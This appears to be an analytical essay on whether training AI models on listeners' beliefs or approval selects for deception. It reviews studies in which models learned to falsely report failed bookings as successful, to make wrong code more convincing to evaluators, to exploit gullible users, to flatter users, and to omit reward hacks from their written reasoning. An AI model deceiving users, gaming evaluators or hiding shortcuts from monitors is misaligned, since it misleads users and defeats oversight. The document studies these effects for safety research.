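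The judge's credences are correct on average, since half of the defendants the judge assigns a credence of 0.5 are guilty and none of those assigned 0 are. The investigation lowers the judge's average squared error from 0.21 to 0.15. But it also raises the judge's credence in the guilt of the 30 convicted innocent people from 0.3 to 0.5, so by Fallis and Lewis's standard, the result misleads the judge about each of them.

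Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls a message deceptive if another available message would have left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. One of Sobel's examples has the same pattern as the courtroom. The sender always sends message B in one state and sometimes in the other, where it is deceptive. But Sobel's sender knows the state and chooses the message, while the prosecutor chooses only the investigation. Once the result is in, the prosecutor cannot send a more accurate message, so the report is not deceptive by Sobel's definition.

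Any deception must therefore lie in the design of the investigation, which training can shape in an AI system. Suppose the user installs a program only if their credence that it works is at least 0.8, and the assistant earns a reward for each installation. The assistant's best policy is to choose tests that pass every working program and three in eight broken ones. The user then installs 75 of every 100 programs, 15 of them broken, after reading only true reports of passed tests. The user is misled about individual programs, though not about the assistant's policy. The reward explains the frequency and direction of these errors, so they are systematic in the sense that outcome-based definitions require.

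Whether to call this deception may depend on what the definition is for. *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2024) proposes a family of definitions and identifies a class of preferences for each. Behaviour is deceptive under a given definition if and only if it harms any player with preferences in the corresponding class. The judge is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same number as without the investigation, so the prosecutor's design harms the judge only by comparison with a more revealing one.

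Kamenica and Gentzkow also show which rewards favour openness towards a listener of this kind. Full disclosure is optimal when the speaker's payoff is a convex function of the listener's belief, meaning that its graph curves upwards. No disclosure is optimal when the function is concave. A reward equal to the listener's credence is linear, so it favours neither. If the listener's credence *b* matches the true frequency, the squared-error reward averages 1 − *b*(1 − *b*), a convex function that is lowest at *b* = 0.5 and rises to 1 at both ends. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor's average reward would be 0.79 for no investigation, 0.85 for the misleading one and 1 for one that revealed everything.

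A reward that ignores the truth can still favour honesty if it is convex in the user's credence, *b*. With a reward of *b*² and a user who knows the policy, the honest assistant averages 0.6 and the one that always reports success averages 0.36. But this works only if the user adjusts to a change of policy before the reward is calculated. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the speaker commits to a way of informing the listener and cannot distort the result afterwards, whereas training usually scores each output against listeners as they currently are. A trusting user's credence is highest after a report of success, so *b*² again favours reporting success every time. The squared-error reward favours honesty whether the user knows the policy or trusts the report.

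### When speaker and listener want the same thing

Rewarding a speaker for the accuracy of a listener's beliefs gives the speaker the same interest as a listener who wants to be right. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a better-informed speaker can convey when the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. In equilibrium, the speaker in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth.

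A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose repair quality ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The user does best when their estimate of the quality is exact, the assistant does best when it is 0.1 too high, and each one's loss is the square of the estimate's distance from their ideal. If the user believed exact figures, the assistant would add 0.1 to all of them, so exact figures can't remain credible. The most the assistant can credibly report is whether the quality is above or below 0.3, and the user then estimates 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it is below. The cutoff is 0.3 because the assistant's ideal estimate for a repair of that quality is 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

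If the assistant's reward is highest when the user overestimates the quality by 0.05, its report can place the quality in one of three intervals. If the most rewarded overestimate is 0.25 or more, no report can be informative. If it is zero, the assistant can report the exact quality and the user can believe it. This agrees with Crawford and Sobel's general finding that receivers do better as their preferences become more similar to the sender's, provided that both settle on the most informative equilibrium.

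That proviso matters because shared interests make honest communication possible but don't guarantee it. Sobel points out that whenever messages don't directly affect payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the listener ignores them all. Every message then earns the same reward, so training cannot favour honest ones.

### Training a model on its listener's errors

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a measure of deception from the listener's beliefs and compared it with human judgements. They used the measure to test eight models, then to train a language model by rewarding it when the listener's beliefs were accurate.

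The conversations cover four tasks. A seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players bargain over books, hats and balls. Language models play both the speaker and the listener. In the first three tasks, the speaker knows five facts, such as whether the house has a garage. A separate language model call estimates what the listener believes about each fact.

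The measure, called belief misalignment, is

(1/*n*) × (‖φ − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖φ − *b*₀‖)

Here φ is the list of true values, each 0 or 1, and *b*₀ and *b*ₙ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's *n* messages. The bars add up the distances between belief and truth across all the facts. In one example, the buyer starts wrong about two features of the house and is right about every feature after three truthful messages, so the score is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67. A positive score means the conversation left the listener further from the truth. The formula does not refer to the speaker's intentions or beliefs, so it is an outcome-based measure.

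Measuring the listener's beliefs can detect deception that contains no false statement. In one example, a customer asks about a laptop's touchscreen, and the sales agent praises its "responsive panel" and "fluid workflow". The customer comes to believe that the laptop has all five features they want, when it has only two. A language model that judged the agent's statements one at a time found none of them deceptive. Abdulhai and colleagues give this conversation a belief misalignment of 0.6, which is the share of features the customer is wrong about. But their formula could give at most 3/7, or 0.43, because the agent sent seven messages.

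#### Agreement with human judgement

Twenty people rated 60 conversations, 15 from each task, for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated most strongly with belief misalignment, at 0.788. The next highest correlation, 0.738, was with how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction. Correlations with the three measures based on judging the speaker's statements ranged from 0.584 to 0.672.

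These results support the view that people judge deception partly by its effects. They are weaker evidence that the direction of the effect matters, since a measure that ignores direction did almost as well. The sample was only 60 conversations, so sampling error alone gives the correlation of 0.788 an uncertainty range of about 0.67 to 0.87.

#### Base and instruction-tuned models

Abdulhai and colleagues compared two base models, trained only to predict text, with versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. The table gives their average belief misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, when the prompt did not ask for deception.

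| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | Llama-3.1-70B, base | Llama-3.1-70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that tuning reduces deception in cooperative tasks but often increases it in the strategic ones, house viewing and bargaining. Their scores show an increase only for house viewing. In bargaining, the smaller model's score halved and the larger model's did not change. For house viewing, they give the larger tuned model a score of 0.52 in the text, but the 235 per cent increase they report matches the 0.67 in their table.

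The paper's summary says that models trained with RLHF deceive "at a rate of 43% on average". In its table, the six tuned models average 0.41 and the two base models average 0.43. The measure is a rescaled distance, not a count of deceptive conversations, so neither figure is a rate. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the paper says elsewhere that the tuned Llama models were produced by supervised training on instructions.

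The rescaling makes the figures hard to interpret. On the house task, the original scores ran from about −1 to 0.5. A conversation that leaves the buyer's errors unchanged scores 0.67 if the rescaling maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, or 0.5 if it uses a range symmetrical around zero. Either way, the smaller tuned model's 0.49 would mean that its buyers on average ended up no worse informed than they began.

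Another result casts doubt on whether the measure detects deception. On the house task, an instruction to lie lowered the larger tuned model's score from 0.68 to 0.47, while an instruction to be honest raised it to 0.75. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training overrides the instruction to lie and that attempts at honesty may overcorrect. The score may also reflect something other than deception, such as the length of the conversation. Because the formula divides by the number of messages, correcting two errors scores −0.67 in three messages but only −0.2 in ten.

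#### What the training changed

In the training experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded the seller in the house task for low belief misalignment. They tried several algorithms, including PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

| Model | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
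| KTO, rewarded for the task only | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| KTO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| REINFORCE, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

PPO reduced misalignment to 0.11, 77.6 per cent below the instruction-tuned model's 0.49. According to the main text, training started from the base model, which would make the fall 74 per cent, from 0.42, but an appendix gives the starting point as an instruction-tuned model. In either case, a reward that depended on the listener's beliefs made the seller's conversations much more informative by the same measure. This is an experimental counterexample to the claim that all such rewards select for deception.

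The task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe the loss as not significant. Something in the training other than honesty may have caused the drop, because a model they trained with the KTO algorithm on the task reward alone also scored 0.40. Supervised training on filtered conversations reduced misalignment to 0.25 and left the task reward at 0.52.

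The listener, whose beliefs determined the reward, was a language model that had not been prompted to suspect deception. The researchers tested the trained seller on new conversations but used the same measure as in training. The results therefore can't show whether human buyers would have been better informed, or whether the seller had learned habits that suit this simulated listener in particular.

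The formula also uses plain distance, which is not a proper scoring rule. This doesn't matter in the house task, because the seller knows all five facts. But a seller who was only 60 per cent sure the neighbourhood was quiet would maximise its expected reward by making the buyer certain of it.

### Where the truth comes from

Abdulhai and colleagues could calculate the listener's errors because they had written the facts themselves. For the repair assistant, a developer might pay experts to thoroughly test the programs used in training, even though ordinary users cannot test programs that thoroughly.

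The experts will make mistakes, and the reward then favours accurate beliefs about their verdicts rather than about the repairs themselves. Occasional random mistakes have little effect. If the experts randomly pass one in ten failed repairs, an honest report of failure still earns about 0.69 more than a false report of success. The false report earns more only if they pass more than about 54 per cent of failed repairs.

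Predictable mistakes are more serious, even when they are rare overall. Suppose the experts catch every program that crashes but never notice one that silently corrupts data, and a quarter of failures are silent. For a silent failure, reporting success earns 0.995 and honestly reporting failure earns 0.265. An assistant that can tell the two kinds of failure apart will score best by admitting to crashes and reporting silent failures as successes. In the cases that nobody can check, the reward therefore favours the belief that the program worked, rather than an accurate belief.

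The same thing happens if the experts rely on the assistant's report to decide whether a repair worked. A persuasive report then changes both the user's credence and the verdict the developer compares it with.

### Saying 0.94 to convey 0.80

Even with perfect labels, a reward for accurate beliefs does not always favour accurate statements. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a small house with many bedrooms. If the seller falsely tells a buyer who cares about bedrooms that the house is big, the buyer may correctly infer that it has many bedrooms. A true statement can also mislead, as when a buyer hears that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. The researchers excluded such connections between facts from their experiments.

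A similar problem arises with credences when listeners discount what they hear. Suppose a listener starts at 50 per cent and moves only half as far, in log-odds, as the speaker's stated probability would justify. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and this listener ends at the square root of the stated odds. If a speaker with a credence of 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) says "80 per cent", the listener ends at odds of 2 to 1, a credence of 0.67. To bring the listener to 4 to 1, the speaker must claim odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

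The squared-error reward is on average 0.822 for saying 0.80 and 0.840 for saying 0.94. The difference is small but always favours the exaggeration. With a listener who overreacts and doubles the log-odds, the same speaker would get the highest average reward by saying 0.67. A policy that could tell the two listeners apart would therefore give them different probabilities for the same event.

On an outcome-based definition, neither statement is deceptive, because each gives its listener the most accurate belief that the speaker can provide. Sobel similarly classes exaggeration as lying without deception when the listener expects it and fully discounts it, and gives inflated letters of recommendation as an example. Whether the speaker is dishonest in misstating its credence is a separate question. But the exaggeration can mislead other readers. Someone who took the 0.94 literally would be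 overconfident by 0.14.

To earn this reward, a model has to predict how a particular listener, with their biases, will respond to its words, and choose words that produce the intended belief. Planting a false belief would require the same skill. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, reversing the sign of the reward would train the seller to leave buyers as badly informed as possible. Rewarding accurate beliefs therefore makes a model more honest in its effects but also better at influencing what people believe, an ability it could use for other purposes if its objective later changed.

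### Removing the incentive to influence the listener

Another approach is to give the system no reason to influence the listener's beliefs. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate" parts of the environment, which are hard to specify a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one example, and there may be no agreed truth against which to score them.

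The path-specific method credits an action only for the effects that do not pass through the delicate part. In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

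For the repair assistant, a developer could calculate the reward as though the user's credence were always 0.6. The assistant's choice of report would then not affect its reward, but writing better code would still increase the reward if the developer also scored the code directly.

An assistant with no incentive to change the user's beliefs may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition: the delicate part should be stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method in a simulation of content recommendation in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat.

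This limit applies to some of the deception in Ward and colleagues' games. In SmartVault, the AI's reward does not depend on the human's guess, so a path-specific objective would have no path to remove and would change nothing. It also would not prevent false reports that a model learned by imitating text.

Training with a path-specific objective can also remove too much. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compares it with another method, shielding, in two small games. In the first, a signaller is strong nine times in ten and otherwise weak. It defends or retreats, and an opponent sees its choice and decides whether to attack. The signaller gains 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. With ordinary training it always defends, so the opponent wrongly takes weak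 signallers to be strong. The path-specific objective leaves out the effect on the opponent, so weak signallers retreat and reveal their type. The signaller's average payoff falls only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.8.

In the second game, the signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a message to the other player, who then bets on the number. The signaller earns something when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more if the other player bet on a particular wrong number. An ordinary agent learns to tell the truth nine times in ten and to lie otherwise. The path-specific agent learns nothing useful, because it can earn only by influencing the other player's bet, and its objective excludes that path. All messages are equally good for it, so they need not carry any information about the number. If they carry none, the other player would be right a third of the time, compared with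 90 per cent with the agent that sometimes lies.

Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. It starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a higher-scoring one only if a check finds no deception. The signaller can therefore still learn to influence the other player by telling the truth. But the check must determine, for every possible situation in the game, what each player believes, whether the signaller intends to cause the other player's decision, and whether the belief in question is true. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that this may be intractable in larger problems. Like a reward for accurate beliefs, the check also requires someone to know the facts.

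## Experiments on models trained for human approval

Developers can train a model on whether people like its work even when nobody knows the facts, and several groups have studied the results. Some measured what listeners came to believe. Others counted false statements, which is weaker evidence under a definition that depends on belief because the false beliefs have to be inferred.

### Evaluators short of time

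Wen and colleagues measured false belief in people. They started with two models of seven billion parameters, small even in 2024. One had learned to imitate people's answers to questions about long passages, along with their arguments for those answers. The other had learned to imitate correct programs. The researchers then trained them with PPO on three different rewards:

- For the questions, a task-specific reward model predicted how people without a time limit had judged answers and arguments.
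- In a second run on the questions, a general reward model predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses.
- For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest of the problem's unit tests, which check its output for a given input. A pilot study had found that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

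In the final evaluation, 35 freelancers judged the answers to the questions and 10 students judged the programs. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose one and argued for it.

| Reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before → after |
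|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong outputs on the same problems. Wrong outputs became much more convincing in all three runs.

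We can also work out which outputs gained the extra approval. Each additional approval raises the approval rate, but it raises the evaluators' error rate if the output is wrong and lowers it if the output is correct. For the programs, both rates rose by about 14 points while correctness barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval must have gone to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer correct ones per 100 answers, so training had not made every argument more persuasive.

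With that reward, evaluators were also wrong more than half the time. People who merely lacked information would be wrong about half the time, so the arguments seem to have misled them.

The evaluators' stated confidence is harder to interpret. After training, more of them approved wrong answers to the questions with 100 per cent confidence, and more approved wrong programs with 75 per cent confidence. But the payment scheme was designed to discourage them from choosing 50 per cent. It was not a proper scoring rule, and Wen and colleagues warn against reading the figures as probabilities.

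Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the results. The error rate rose for 71 per cent of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76 per cent with the general one and 90 per cent for the programs, so a few gullible people were not responsible either.

The trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed those tests. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests but failed the first one that the evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set but passed every test the evaluator tried.

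The programming reward came from two automatic tests, so it did not depend on anyone's belief. Wen and colleagues chose those tests to imitate human checking, and the reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts than true correctness did (0.59 against 0.49). But the model gained nothing from an evaluator's mistake. Under Kenton and colleagues' benefit condition, the wrong programs are therefore closer to SmartVault's coordinates than to a lie that earns a reward. The rewards for the questions are closer to belief-scored signals, because they came from models of human judgement.

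### The same models trained on correctness

Reinforcement learning might make a model's mistakes more convincing no matter what it rewards. To check this, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models with rewards for correctness, using the reference answers for the questions and the full set of tests for the programs. People then evaluated the results on 160 of the original 250 problems.

Correctness improved, so the training method could improve it. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the original rewards. Because the method and the starting models were the same, the difference in reward likely caused the different results.

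On the questions, however, the model trained on correctness often gave unconvincing explanations, and many evaluators said they were unsure. This reward did not favor explanations that helped evaluators see that an answer was right, whereas a reward for the accuracy of their beliefs would have. On the programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated, perhaps because they could run the code themselves.

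Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs by training a classifier on the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. The classifier did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two simple tests. A detector that works on deception planted by researchers may therefore miss misleading behaviour that arises from an ordinary reward.

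### Users who cannot see the error

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on the reactions of ordinary users, who, unlike paid evaluators, don't have the job of looking for mistakes. Language models played the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of an assistant, labelled some with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the simulated user, and used KTO to train the next version. The first version was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the starting situations.

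One of the four settings closely resembles the repair assistant. A user asks for help with a booking, such as a flight, and the assistant's booking tool returns an error. The user cannot see the tool and tends to give a thumbs-down when told about the error. Over several rounds, the assistant stopped admitting failures. Instead, it said the booking had succeeded, questioned whether the user should make the trip at all, or acted as though it had not yet tried to book, for instance by asking for more details.

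The first response is a false statement, and the other two can mislead without saying anything false. Williams and colleagues counted these behaviours by having another language model label the conversations. They did not ask the simulated users what they believed, so the false belief is inferred. The inference is reasonable because a user who cannot see the error and gives a thumbs-up after "your flight is booked" has presumably accepted the claim. Users also give their ratings immediately, so the training signal does not reflect a later discovery at the airport that there is no booking.

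The other settings are less clearly about deception. In one, users ask for support in doing something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage them. In another, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. Both behaviors can be harmful without giving anyone a new false belief. In the last setting, users are unsure whether to do something risky, and the assistant learned to leave out the bad consequences. This is more plausibly deception, but Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic, because users who take the risk have a good experience and then rate the conversation more highly.

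#### A vulnerable minority

All the users in those experiments rewarded bad behaviour. Real users vary, so Williams and colleagues changed the setting in which users ask for support. Most users now preferred sound advice, and a minority rewarded encouragement. The minority's descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the majority's implied that they made their own decisions.

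Even when the minority was only 2 per cent of users, the assistant learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while continuing to give the others appropriate advice. A good average rating can therefore hide a policy that misbehaves only with users who reward it for doing so. Someone testing the assistant with typical users would probably not notice the misbehaviour.

The researchers wrote the users' weakness into the simulation, so their experiment shows that a model can find and exploit such a weakness during training, but not how many real users have it. Still, the assistant found the rewarded behaviour within a few rounds by random sampling alone, even though it began with safety training. Limited exploration gave little protection, probably because "your flight is booked" and "go ahead" are short, ordinary sentences that a model can easily produce by chance.

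Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the assistant's scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure developers. Removing conversations that another language model flagged as problematic worked better in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The manipulative assistants often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

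### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In El and Zou's experiments, the reward depends on which of two messages a simulated audience prefers. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 audience members with different personalities. Each one reads two messages about the same product, candidate or news event, comments on them and picks a favourite. In the simpler of two training methods, the researchers fine-tune the model on the message the majority preferred. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments.

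The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared each with its original version on new products, candidates and events. GPT-4o then compared every message with its source and flagged false claims. The table shows the results for the three kinds of false claim. "Gain" is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50 per cent, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain, winning messages | Gain, text feedback | False claims, original | False claims, winning messages | False claims, text feedback |
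|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The increases sound larger in relative terms. For example, El and Zou's summary reports a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing for Llama with text feedback, where the rate went from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. If each of the 1,024 test products had one pitch, that is about three more misleading pitches, which could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the largest increase, in which Qwen's false social media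 posts rose from about 17 to 49.

The summary also pairs that 14.0 per cent rise with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The social media figures both come from Qwen with text feedback, which gained 7.5 points while its disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent.

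Two rows count against a simple link between winning and lying. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so that audience cannot have liked posts simply for being false. Qwen's sales pitches contained more false claims after training but won hardly any more often. If that increase in false claims was not due to chance, the audience's preferences do not obviously explain it.

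El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches and asked which would make them more likely to buy, but did not measure what the audience believed. People chose the pitch from Llama with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to its 55.9 per cent with the simulated audience, which suggests that the simulation predicted people's choices well. But a buyer might have preferred the livelier writing without noticing a false claim about the material, and most of the pitches contained no flagged claim.

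### User ratings in ChatGPT

One case comes from a product in public use, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began reversing three days later. The listeners were real users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had become one of several rewards in training. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The later account is more useful for judging what caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thought that together they had made the model sycophantic. The company did not compare two versions that differed only in whether training used the ratings, so any estimate of the ratings' effect is an informed guess.

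Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. Those reactions included the same kind of rating that training had rewarded, so they were unlikely to reveal a fault that the ratings had encouraged.

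OpenAI published no figures for false statements or false beliefs. Some of the behaviour probably misled people. Agreeing with a user who is wrong can make the user more confident in the error, and by Fallis and Lewis's standard this is misleading even though the user already held the false belief. Other behaviour, such as fuelling a user's anger, need not involve a false belief. The episode is therefore good evidence that approval can be a poor guide to quality in a widely used product, but weak evidence about deception.

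### A penalty on written reasoning

Williams and colleagues filtered out bad conversations but were sometimes left with subtler ones. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a related problem at Google in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that only works on the known tests. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find reward hacks.

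In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google estimated the effect of the mistake by analysing a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The proportion of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

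These measures should be kept separate. If the 26 per cent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start would become 126 by the end. The number the model left unmentioned in its reasoning would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61 per cent fall would then come from the model using fewer of these words rather than from it omitting more shortcuts entirely.

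Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the grader, and the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the view that the penalty itself made the model discuss them less. It does not show whether the penalty also made shortcuts more common, because the quoted passage doesn't report how often they appeared in the second run's solutions.

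The accident is better described as training on appearance, of which rewarding a particular belief is one possible case. If we treat the grader as a listener, the penalty works like a reward for the belief "the model took no shortcut". The grader relied partly on the reasoning, so the model could raise its score by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning, without changing its solution. The repair assistant is rewarded for not mentioning a failure in the same way. But a crude penalty on certain words would have the same effect without depending on anyone's beliefs.

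Whether the training produced deception depends on its effect on people who later read the model's reasoning. At the start of the run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten shortcuts, so a reader could reasonably assume there were none when it mentioned none. By the end, a reader who still assumed this would be wrong more often. Kenton and colleagues would count such an omission as deception if the reader's response to it benefits the model. Google measured how often the model omitted shortcuts, but not what any reader believed.

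### Selection, imitation and plain error

A false statement from a trained model has at least three possible explanations: the training signal selected for it, the model picked it up from human-written text (as when it repeats a popular myth), or the model made a mistake. Chen and colleagues' survey, *AI Deception*, lists imitation of data and badly specified rewards as separate sources of deception, and attributes hallucination to a lack of ability. A single output is seldom enough to tell which explanation is right, but each would lead us to expect different results when researchers change the training.

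| Comparison | Selection by the signal | Imitation of text | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before and after training on approval | Rewarded falsehoods become more common or more convincing | Little change unless training adds new text | No consistent change in how convincing errors are |
| Copies trained on approval and on correctness | The approval-trained copy's errors are more convincing | Both copies' errors are about equally convincing | Both copies' errors are about equally convincing |
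| Errors that raise the score and errors that lower it | Mostly errors that raise it | Whatever pattern the text contains | Both kinds |
| Groups of listeners who reward different things | Falsehoods appear where listeners reward them | Differences already exist before training | No difference between groups |

If approval rises while accuracy stays flat, growing ability cannot explain the rise, and plain error gives no reason to expect it. Training might still have improved the writing in general, making both correct and wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues' results count against that explanation, because correct outputs gained little or no approval. The copies they trained on correctness provide the second comparison in the table. Together, these results make their study the strongest evidence here that a training signal selected for outputs that cause false beliefs.

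Imitation still contributed. The question-answering model had already learned to invent evidence before its training on approval, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The reward made them more convincing to evaluators. Shapira and colleagues' formula leads us to expect something like this, since a reward changes a behaviour most when the starting model already shows it fairly often.

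In Williams and colleagues' experiment with a mixed population of users, one assistant treated two groups differently, in line with what each group rewarded. Text about gullible people might also teach a model to treat them differently, but this assistant had behaved well with nearly everyone before it was trained for approval. Error would not explain such a neat split between the groups either. The evidence that training selected the behavior is strong, though it concerns harmful encouragement more than false belief.

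El and Zou's results are harder to interpret. Their comparison of models before and after training suggests that selection affected Qwen's social media posts. But fine-tuning a model on its own messages could change how often it invents details, whichever messages the researchers chose. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience. Some of the flagged claims also look like ordinary slips. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model wrote 80 in its post, a number readers have no obvious reason to prefer. Counting how many such errors make a story more or less dramatic would help distinguish slips from the effects of selection.

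Wei and colleagues rewarded a model playing a prosecutor for raising a juror's credence in guilt, and it invented more evidence as training went on. Abdulhai and colleagues' seller misled its listener less when it was rewarded for the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. The two experiments used different tasks, models and listeners, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the reward alone. To test the claim about belief-scored signals more directly, researchers could train copies of one model on each reward, with the same facts and the same listener, so that only the reward differed. They could then measure the beliefs of people who had taken no part in the training.

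## Whether deception requires an intention

The booking assistant that learned to say "your flight is booked" after an error may never have intended to fool anyone. If so, many philosophers would say that it misled its users without deceiving them, even if it regularly caused false beliefs and earned high reward by doing so.

### Honest mishaps

The main argument for requiring an intention is that people often mislead each other by accident. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Her statement is true and she made it in good faith, but it caused a false belief. Carson, who requires an intention, would say that she misled Paul but did not deceive him. James Edwin Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, requires both an intention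 and that the deceiver cause the false belief by creating evidence. Under his definition, Andrew can deceive Ben about vampires by writing a book that purports to prove they exist, but not by drugging Ben until he believes in them.

Chisholm and Feehan's 1977 paper is titled "The intent to deceive", but according to the encyclopedia, the two philosophers accept that deception can be unintentional. Under the definition the encyclopedia draws from their paper, a person deceives someone by causing them to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss a true one, or by allowing any of this to happen. By this definition, Steffi deceives Paul, and an adult who doesn't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus deceives the child.

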